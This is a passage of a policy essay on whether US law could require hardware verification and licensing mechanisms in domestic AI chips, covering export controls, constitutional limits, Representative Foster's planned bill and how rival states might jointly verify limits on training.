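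Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have been controlling. The model's weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself, but ordinary users never receive them. The model's answers might count as technology if they contain information needed to make or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyber-attacks. The order restricted access to the running model, which is the hardest of the three to call an export.

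Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that chatting with Fable counts as an export under the deemed-export rule. The rule requires a "release" of technology, and BIS wrote in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not enough. Someone who types a question and reads the reply sees none of the model's weights or code. The government could answer that access makes distillation (training another model on Fable's replies) possible. But the rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though skilled engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code. If that possibility does not make object code a release, the possibility of distillation probably should not make a chat with Fable one either.

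BIS's past advice also counts against the order. Mayer Brown's lawyers cite three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the agency treated remote access to software as outside its controls. On 18 June, two House members from each party asked in a letter about the order whether Commerce had followed the consultation process the law requires before identifying an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

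Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). The government withdrew the order a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. The theory is weak but could still be useful to an administration, because a company facing immediate penalties will probably comply before a judge can rule. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of milder remedies and of a standard way to evaluate models.

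### Which powers could support a chip mandate

The Anthropic order restricted who could use two finished models but did not limit training. It would not have applied to a team of American citizens training a model ten times larger on the Texan cluster that month.

Export law would be an awkward basis for requiring chip mechanisms in a domestic developer's cluster. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code, so a Canadian engineer who runs a program on an H100 in Texas has not received an export of the chip. BIS could come closer to requiring the mechanisms by controlling model weights again. A developer would then need licences for foreign staff who handle the weights, and BIS might grant them only if the weights stayed on chips with hardware attestation. That would protect weights, but it would not cover a developer where only Americans handle them.

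The government could also try to use its emergency economic powers, which the Treasury uses for sanctions and which cover some cloud services. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, these powers are an even weaker basis for the Anthropic order. Congress has barred their use to restrict "informational materials", partly to protect free speech, and a model's answers arguably count as such materials.

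The Defense Production Act is a better basis for collecting information than for requiring chip mechanisms. It lets the President require reports, issue subpoenas and inspect records and premises. An administration might argue that a chip's signed count of its operations is just a more reliable report. Making every developer install new hardware to produce the count would be harder to defend, and a licence that stops a chip does much more than collect information. Congress also has to renew most of the Act's powers periodically, so a duty based on them could lapse.

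A general operating licence would probably need a new statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to claim a power of great economic importance, and a power to switch off the country's AI clusters would surely qualify. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should also write the standards and procedures if the federal government wants to switch models on and off.

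The developers' own proposals for new law mostly deal with what happens after training. As Khan describes them, OpenAI's would require government evaluation before release but would not let the evaluator block the release, while Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed testing. In the hidden-run example, either evaluation would come after 27 May, when training was over.

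### Search, property and speech

The Constitution would shape a domestic mandate, but it probably would not rule one out. The Fourth Amendment limits government searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses entry, although a neutral inspection plan can justify one without evidence of a violation. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it held that a business must normally have a chance to challenge a demand for its records before it faces a penalty. The Court has exempted only a few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing and mining.

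A chip that continuously sent data to officials would give its owner no obvious point at which to object. The flexHEG design would be easier to defend because the owner reviews each certificate before handing it over and could go to court first. A processor that searched a developer's code for signs of wrongdoing would look much more like a continuous search without a warrant.

Property law protects owners from having to admit outsiders. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) held that California had to pay farms if it gave union organisers a right to enter their land, but the Court did not rule out inspections as a condition of a licence or permit. Compulsory embedded evaluation would be legally safer if it were such a condition. Trade secrets are also property under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), but the government may require a company to disclose them in return for permission to sell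 a product if the company knows the terms in advance. A certificate that reveals only whether a run stayed below a limit would avoid most of the trade-secret problem.

A rule requiring chips to report data may survive a First Amendment challenge more easily than one requiring developers to write reports. Courts accept compulsory statements of plain fact more readily than compulsory opinions on disputed subjects. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and misinformation. A developer could argue that an essay on catastrophic risk resembles those reports, but it would struggle to make that argument about a number reported by a chip. A cap on training raises a different question, which is whether building a model is protected expression. The Supreme Court has not settled that question.

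Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon shows why procedure matters most for a mechanism that can stop chips. On 27 February 2026 the Defense Department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, and officials told agencies and military contractors to stop dealing with it. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record of its reasons "slim". The judge ruled in August that the department had violated Anthropic's First and Fifth Amendment rights, according to the Congressional Research Service, but in September an appeals court upheld a second designation made under a different statute.

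The judge had first blocked the government's actions on 26 March, 27 days after they began. Suppose Anthropic's chips had needed a new operating licence every 30 days, with renewal dates spread evenly, and officials had refused every renewal from 27 February. By the time the judge acted, 90% of the chips would have stopped. Anthropic would no doubt have asked for a faster ruling, but its models would have been failing while it waited. A licensing statute could reduce that risk by keeping licences valid until a court had heard the developer's challenge. But this would also let a dangerous developer keep running its chips, so the statute would need a narrow emergency exception and a judge available within hours.

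## How mechanisms might come to apply at home

If a general operating licence for American chips needs a new statute, Congress would need a reason to pass one. Export controls might gradually create that reason by putting mechanisms into chips everywhere and giving officials practice in using them. A reason could also arise suddenly if the United States reached an agreement with China, because each government would want to check that the other's developers were keeping to the terms.

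### One chip for every market

A designer that has to add a mechanism to exported chips may find it cheaper to add it to all its chips. Major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years, according to Transformer, and a second version needs its own design work and testing. If the second version cost $100 million and the mechanism added $20 to the cost of making each chip, the designer would save money by leaving the mechanism in its domestic chips unless it sold more than 5 million domestically.

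Rules about what a chip must contain are the most likely to spread this way. S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025) described the first House version of the Chip Security Act as requiring manufacturers to build location verification into their products. *Foster Bill*, an article in the French AI trade publication ActuIA, predicted that every designer of AI chips, from AMD and Intel to specialised startups, would have to add tracking and security modules. The June 2026 version of the Act also accepts site audits and inventories, which would add nothing to chips, whether used in the US or exported.

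Chips used in the United States may already contain most of what location checks need. James Petrie told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's own documentation, the cryptographic key needed for location tracking is already inside its processors. But use of the key depends on software, and Nvidia can set different terms for that software in different countries. The Fleet Intelligence requirement, for example, applies only outside the United States. A common design would make a later domestic rule cheaper and quicker to introduce, but it doesn't require anyone in the United States to use the mechanism.

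Export rules could also affect chips before they enter America. According to Holland & Knight, the November BIS rule requires a licence for chip factories and packaging companies to transfer certain advanced chips whose designers lack approved or authorised status. Many chips bound for Texas come from factories in Taiwan. BIS could in principle approve only designers that included a security mechanism, and the chips in Texas would then have it too. BIS hasn't done this, and the operator in Texas could still leave the mechanism switched off.

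Officials would learn from an export scheme as well. After a few years the Commerce Department would know how often lawfully held chips fail to respond, how smugglers try to get around the server checks and how many inspectors it needs. That experience would help it run a registry of American chips, but would not necessarily teach it to measure a training run.

### The encryption precedent

In the 1990s the United States limited the encryption that companies could export, to keep strong codes out of foreign hands. Exported mass-market software could generally use secret keys of no more than 40 bits, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about eight days by trying possible keys, mainly on 120 workstations. The versions sold to Americans could use 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number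 of possible values, so nobody could break those by trying every key.

Freethink's opinion piece *Governing AGI* is partly right in arguing that companies were unwilling to maintain separate American and international versions, so the weaker standard became the default even in the United States. Netscape did make two versions of its web browser, but Americans had to confirm that they were eligible before downloading the stronger one, and many used the weaker one instead.

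The parallel with AI chips is poor. The encryption limit weakened the product, so Americans who used the export version were less secure, whereas a location check adds a function without slowing the chip. A browser also has to work with websites worldwide, but a cluster in Texas does not have to match one in Malaysia. And Nvidia sells its chips in large orders to buyers it can identify, so it can treat Texan and Malaysian customers differently much more easily than Netscape could separate American from foreign users across millions of downloads.

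Nvidia's H20, the less advanced chip it made for China, is more comparable to Netscape's weaker browser. American customers kept buying faster chips, and the H20 did not become the standard at home.

The history of encryption gives more support to Nvidia's warning about security. The US relaxed its limits on encryption exports in January 2000, but much software kept the weak settings made for export. In 2015, researchers showed that an attacker could trick many websites and browsers into using these settings, which put American users at risk even though the settings no longer served a purpose. A dormant licence function in domestic chips could create a similar risk if designers forgot about it or secured it badly.

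Some lawmakers tried to extend encryption controls from exports to the domestic market. In September 1997 the House Intelligence Committee rewrote a bill meant to loosen the export limits. Its version would have required encryption products sold in the United States to give the authorities a way to read messages. Technology companies and civil liberties groups opposed the change, and the bill never became law. The export rules had given supporters of a domestic mandate an opportunity to propose one, but they still had to win support for applying it to Americans' own computers.

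### Representative Foster's planned bill

Foster's plan is the most likely way for an export measure to put an off-switch in American clusters. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he would introduce stricter legislation the following year. It would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and chips would have to verify their licences before connecting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Neither that account of the interview nor Infobae's mentions whether the bill would cover chips in the United States, and Foster has not yet introduced it.

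Foster seems to be thinking about smuggling. In the interview he predicted pressure on companies to do "a very good job of the geographic validation of where the chip actually is". In a 2025 statement published by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, he called the Chip Security Act "an important step in protecting our exports". The start-up lock he proposed that year depended on an export licence. A chip that stays in Texas doesn't need one, so the lock would probably not have affected the Texan developer.

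But if only exported chips were locked, a front company in Texas could buy unlocked chips and smuggle them to China, where they would run indefinitely. To stop those chips from working, the law would have to require licences for chips sold in the United States too. Foster's aim therefore gives him a reason to cover chips sold domestically, even if he doesn't want to regulate American developers.

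In a talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster, who has a doctorate in physics and has designed chips, describes how a data centre could confirm where its chips are. A trusted module close to the GPUs would time their replies, and a reply within 10 microseconds shows that a GPU is no more than a mile away. This is much more precise than checking a chip in Malaysia from a server in Kuala Lumpur, but someone has to install a module at every site.

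If Foster's bill covered domestic chips, the Texan data centre might have one of these modules, and its 100,000 chips would renew their licences as long as the module could locate them. The mechanism would then bind the developer in all four senses, because it would be present, switched on and required by law, and someone other than the developer would hold the keys. Like any location check, however, it would not limit training.

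If chips used at home needed a renewable location licence, the government would have a working off-switch, which it lacks today. A later Congress could then make renewal depend on a satisfactory audit of the developer's training, without requiring a chip redesign. People who want the mechanisms to bind domestic developers might therefore welcome a location licence, while cloud companies and developers would have reason to demand an exemption.

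Foster's party will be in a better position to pass the bill from January 2027, when Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). With 56 senators, they would still need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most Senate bills need to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take up to 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Anti-smuggling measures have won Republican votes on that scale before. Winning Republican support for a licence for American data centres would be much harder, and Democrats have other plans for domestic developers. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to add audits and disclosure for AI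 systems that help to build new models. They describe no provisions in the bill that involve chips.

### Whether an exemption would harden

An export-only law could make a domestic rule less likely. The clause on domestic chips in the House text of the Chip Security Act does not prohibit anything, but courts sometimes infer limits from what Congress chose not to regulate. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco, partly because Congress had passed several narrower tobacco laws on the understanding that the agency lacked that power. If BIS later tried to require mechanisms on domestic chips under an older statute, a developer could argue that Congress had considered them in 2026 and left them out.

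This would constrain an agency much more than Congress, which can pass a new law whenever it has the votes, as it did for tobacco in 2009. Policy on AI chips has also changed too often to look settled. President Trump revoked the 2023 reporting duty within 15 months, and BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule without ever enforcing it.

Time may be a bigger obstacle than precedent. Under the House timetable, the first enhanced mechanisms might not reach exported chips until the end of 2030. If Nvidia sold American customers a version without them until then, the last of those chips would remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, by Petrie and Aarne's estimate, or until sometime between late 2033 and late 2034. If Nvidia instead built one version for everyone, a domestic rule could take effect much sooner. So how much starting with exports would delay domestic coverage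 depends heavily on a decision by Nvidia that the bill does not control.

If domestic chips are exempt at first, cloud companies and frontier developers would have a strong reason to oppose a later bill that covers them, and by then they would have spent several more years and hundreds of billions of dollars building clusters under the old rules.

### Binding developers only if rivals are bound

A common objection to limiting American developers alone is that Chinese developers would carry on. If the Texan developer had to stop at 10²⁶ operations while a developer in Shanghai could go on to 10²⁷, the limit might only change which country built the more dangerous model. People who find this persuasive would bind American developers only if an agreement bound their rivals too.

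The argument for waiting until China agrees is strong for a tight cap on training but weak for a requirement to produce certificates. If each doubling of America's advantage in training compute is worth about three and a quarter months, as estimated earlier, a rule that halved American training compute would shorten the lead by that much. Checks that raised the cost of computing by only 5% would shorten it by about a week.

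Starting first might also help a government in negotiations, because hardware already tested in its own country's data centres would be more convincing than a design on paper. But the government would have given up a possible concession before the talks began.

### What two mistrustful states would need

Aarne and Petrie think rival governments could rely on the same mechanism only if an international body set a standard for flexHEG devices, oversaw how factories make them, and kept a registry of chips, chip factories and data centres. If the United States and China agreed to stop any training run at 10²⁶ operations, for example, each would fear that the other had a secret way to switch off its chips, or to cheat.

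The two governments would first need a design that both could trust. Aarne and Petrie argue that existing commercial security features would be a poor choice because companies design them for lower stakes, rush them to market and build them tightly into their own products. An open-source design would be better because anyone could inspect it, though an expert might still miss a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing suspicions that the National Security Agency planted subtle flaws in two American encryption standards. They suggest that engineers from both countries could design the most sensitive parts together from the start and justify every choice to each other.

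If the countries could not cooperate that closely, each might make its own auditing processor, with both installed in every device. The two processors would follow the same specification, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A back door in the American processor would not help Washington unless the Chinese one had the same flaw. Aarne and Petrie estimate that using two processors might raise the extra cost from, say, 5% to 10%.

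Each side could also build the sealed enclosures for the other's chips, since each has a reason to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not let the other side build the processor inside. If China built the processor for the Texan cluster, a hidden flaw in the operating licence might let Beijing stop American chips.

A trusted design would be useless if a factory secretly built something else, so the agreement would also need joint oversight of production. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras and inspectors from each bloc in the factories, background checks on staff, and sealed packaging for every shipment. Someone other than the manufacturer would test each auditing processor. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, much more thoroughly.

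If a cheat slips *n* compromised devices into production and inspectors sample a share *p* of all devices, the chance that they pick at least one compromised device is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Sampling one in 1,000 gives these results:

| Compromised devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.99% |

Sampling is therefore a good defence against a hidden frontier training run, which would need thousands of compromised devices, but a poor one against theft. Aarne and Petrie point out that a spy might need only one compromised device to copy a powerful model out of the protected system. They also propose allocating finished devices to customers at random, so that anyone who got a compromised batch through the factory could not count on buying it.

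Both sides would also need to account for chips without the mechanism. Otherwise, China could keep to the limit on every registered chip and train a larger model on a secret stockpile. The registry would help reveal missing chips, and Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for secret factories and data centres, much as they do with nuclear technology. They accept that small amounts of unregistered computing would escape, and think consumer graphics cards could probably be exempt.

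Control of updates may be the hardest condition for Washington to accept. Somebody has to change the rules on the devices when engineers find a flaw or the agreed limit goes out of date. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring a consensus or a supermajority of approvers for these changes. Each set of rules would expire after a limited time, with a permanent baseline to fall back on. If the approvers included both governments and had to be unanimous, the Texan developer could not get a higher limit without Beijing's consent. Washington would have the same veto over clusters in China, so neither side could easily change the rules in its own favour.

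### MIRI's much lower limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants to halt the race to build superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and move clusters larger than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. They would verify compliance by tracking AI chips and monitoring their use. The agreement would also prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer or made violations harder to detect.

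A domestic rule set at 10²⁶ operations would restrict the largest new models. The limit in MIRI's proposed treaty would end frontier training altogether, since the Texan cluster would reach it in about seven hours. MIRI designed the treaty to do this, and concedes that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

A treaty with the same terms for the United States and China would affect the United States more, because most of the chips under inspection would be there. Chinese negotiators might like a limit on training that removed America's advantage. To agree to it, American negotiators would have to believe that the danger from further training was worse than losing that advantage.

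### Whether one-sided mechanisms damage trust

An agreement like this would need Chinese officials to believe that a mechanism in a chip does only what its designers claim. Export rules may already have made that harder to believe. TRT World reported that China's top cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia in 2025 over whether location features could act as backdoors giving the United States access to secure systems, which Nvidia firmly denied.

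The episode is evidence of distrust, but it doesn't show that Beijing would reject every chip mechanism. China objected to a function that an American company would control under an American law to keep chips out of China. A jointly designed device with shared keys would be a different proposal. Chinese officials also had a commercial reason to cast doubt on Nvidia, since Huawei sells competing chips. The regulator acted months before Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, so its suspicion did not depend on any tracking product that customers could install.

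Chinese companies' demand for American hardware is another reason to doubt how deep the distrust goes. They have kept renting Nvidia chips abroad and, on most estimates, buying smuggled ones. Legal sales are harder to interpret. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, and none had shipped. Beijing's suspicion might be part of the reason, but so might American licence conditions or delays.

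An export rule with an off-switch would probably harm negotiations over a shared mechanism more than one with location checks. A location check reveals where a chip is, which a government might resent but could tolerate. Foster's operating licence would let an issuer under American law stop a foreign customer's chips, the kind of power that Aarne and Petrie think rival states would refuse to give each other. If Congress gave Washington that power over exported chips alone, Chinese negotiators could cite it against any American proposal for a mechanism covering both countries.

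There is less evidence about allied governments, and it is mostly predictions. Transformer warns that if foreign governments distrust tracked chips, Huawei could become a more attractive supplier, although its chips are still far behind in quality and scale. ActuIA calls the mechanisms a significant obstacle to technological sovereignty for all countries and doubts that every government would accept them. Other American controls already disadvantage some friendly countries. Holland & Knight's lawyers note that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" under the November BIS rule, so those without existing approval face immediate disruption.

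Putting the same mechanisms in American clusters would answer part of the allies' complaint. A French developer could no longer object that its American rival trains models in Texas without similar restrictions. It could still object to an American company or agency controlling the mechanisms, unless that control were shared or local.

Supporters of export mechanisms can reply that an agreement will need the technology anyway, and that export rules will pay for it. They have a point about some components. Aarne and Petrie expect that companies and governments may have used existing security technology for some AI governance purposes before negotiations begin, and think that existing software and processor designs could be adapted fairly easily. A government that wanted a quick interim agreement might have nothing else to use. But what Nvidia now offers lacks the parts that make a mechanism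 trustworthy to a rival.

| | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | What mistrustful states would need |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia's own attestation system | Open, joint or duplicated |
| Production | Nvidia and its suppliers | Inspectors from each side in the factories |
| Chips accounted for | Nvidia chips whose operators install the software | All powerful AI chips, including those without the mechanism |
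| Control | Nvidia's servers decide whether a chip passes | Both sides approve changes to the rules |

Location checks also do nothing to develop strong enclosures, which Aarne and Petrie expect will require new collaborative design. Export rules would produce more of what an agreement needs if Commerce favoured open designs and let foreign experts test them. That would cost little and might reassure allies even if China never signed anything.

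### The pledges of 2026

In 2026, leaders of AI companies and governments spoke more about pacing AI development, but their main commitments did not include verification on American chips. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators, industry-wide coordination and global cooperation, but the pledges Anthropic and OpenAI made in response cover only the evaluators. The White House Accord also relies on people rather than chips.

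Talks between governments were at an even earlier stage. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios. An incident channel might build some trust, but it doesn't require either government to allow chip inspections.

Embedded evaluators might be enough for an agreement among American companies, which could all accept the same evaluators and sue each other in the same courts. They would be less convincing in an agreement between the United States and China, because each government would be unlikely to rely on an evaluator chosen by a developer in the other country. If the two governments agreed on a limit, they would have to admit each other's inspectors to their data centres or find a device that both trusted.
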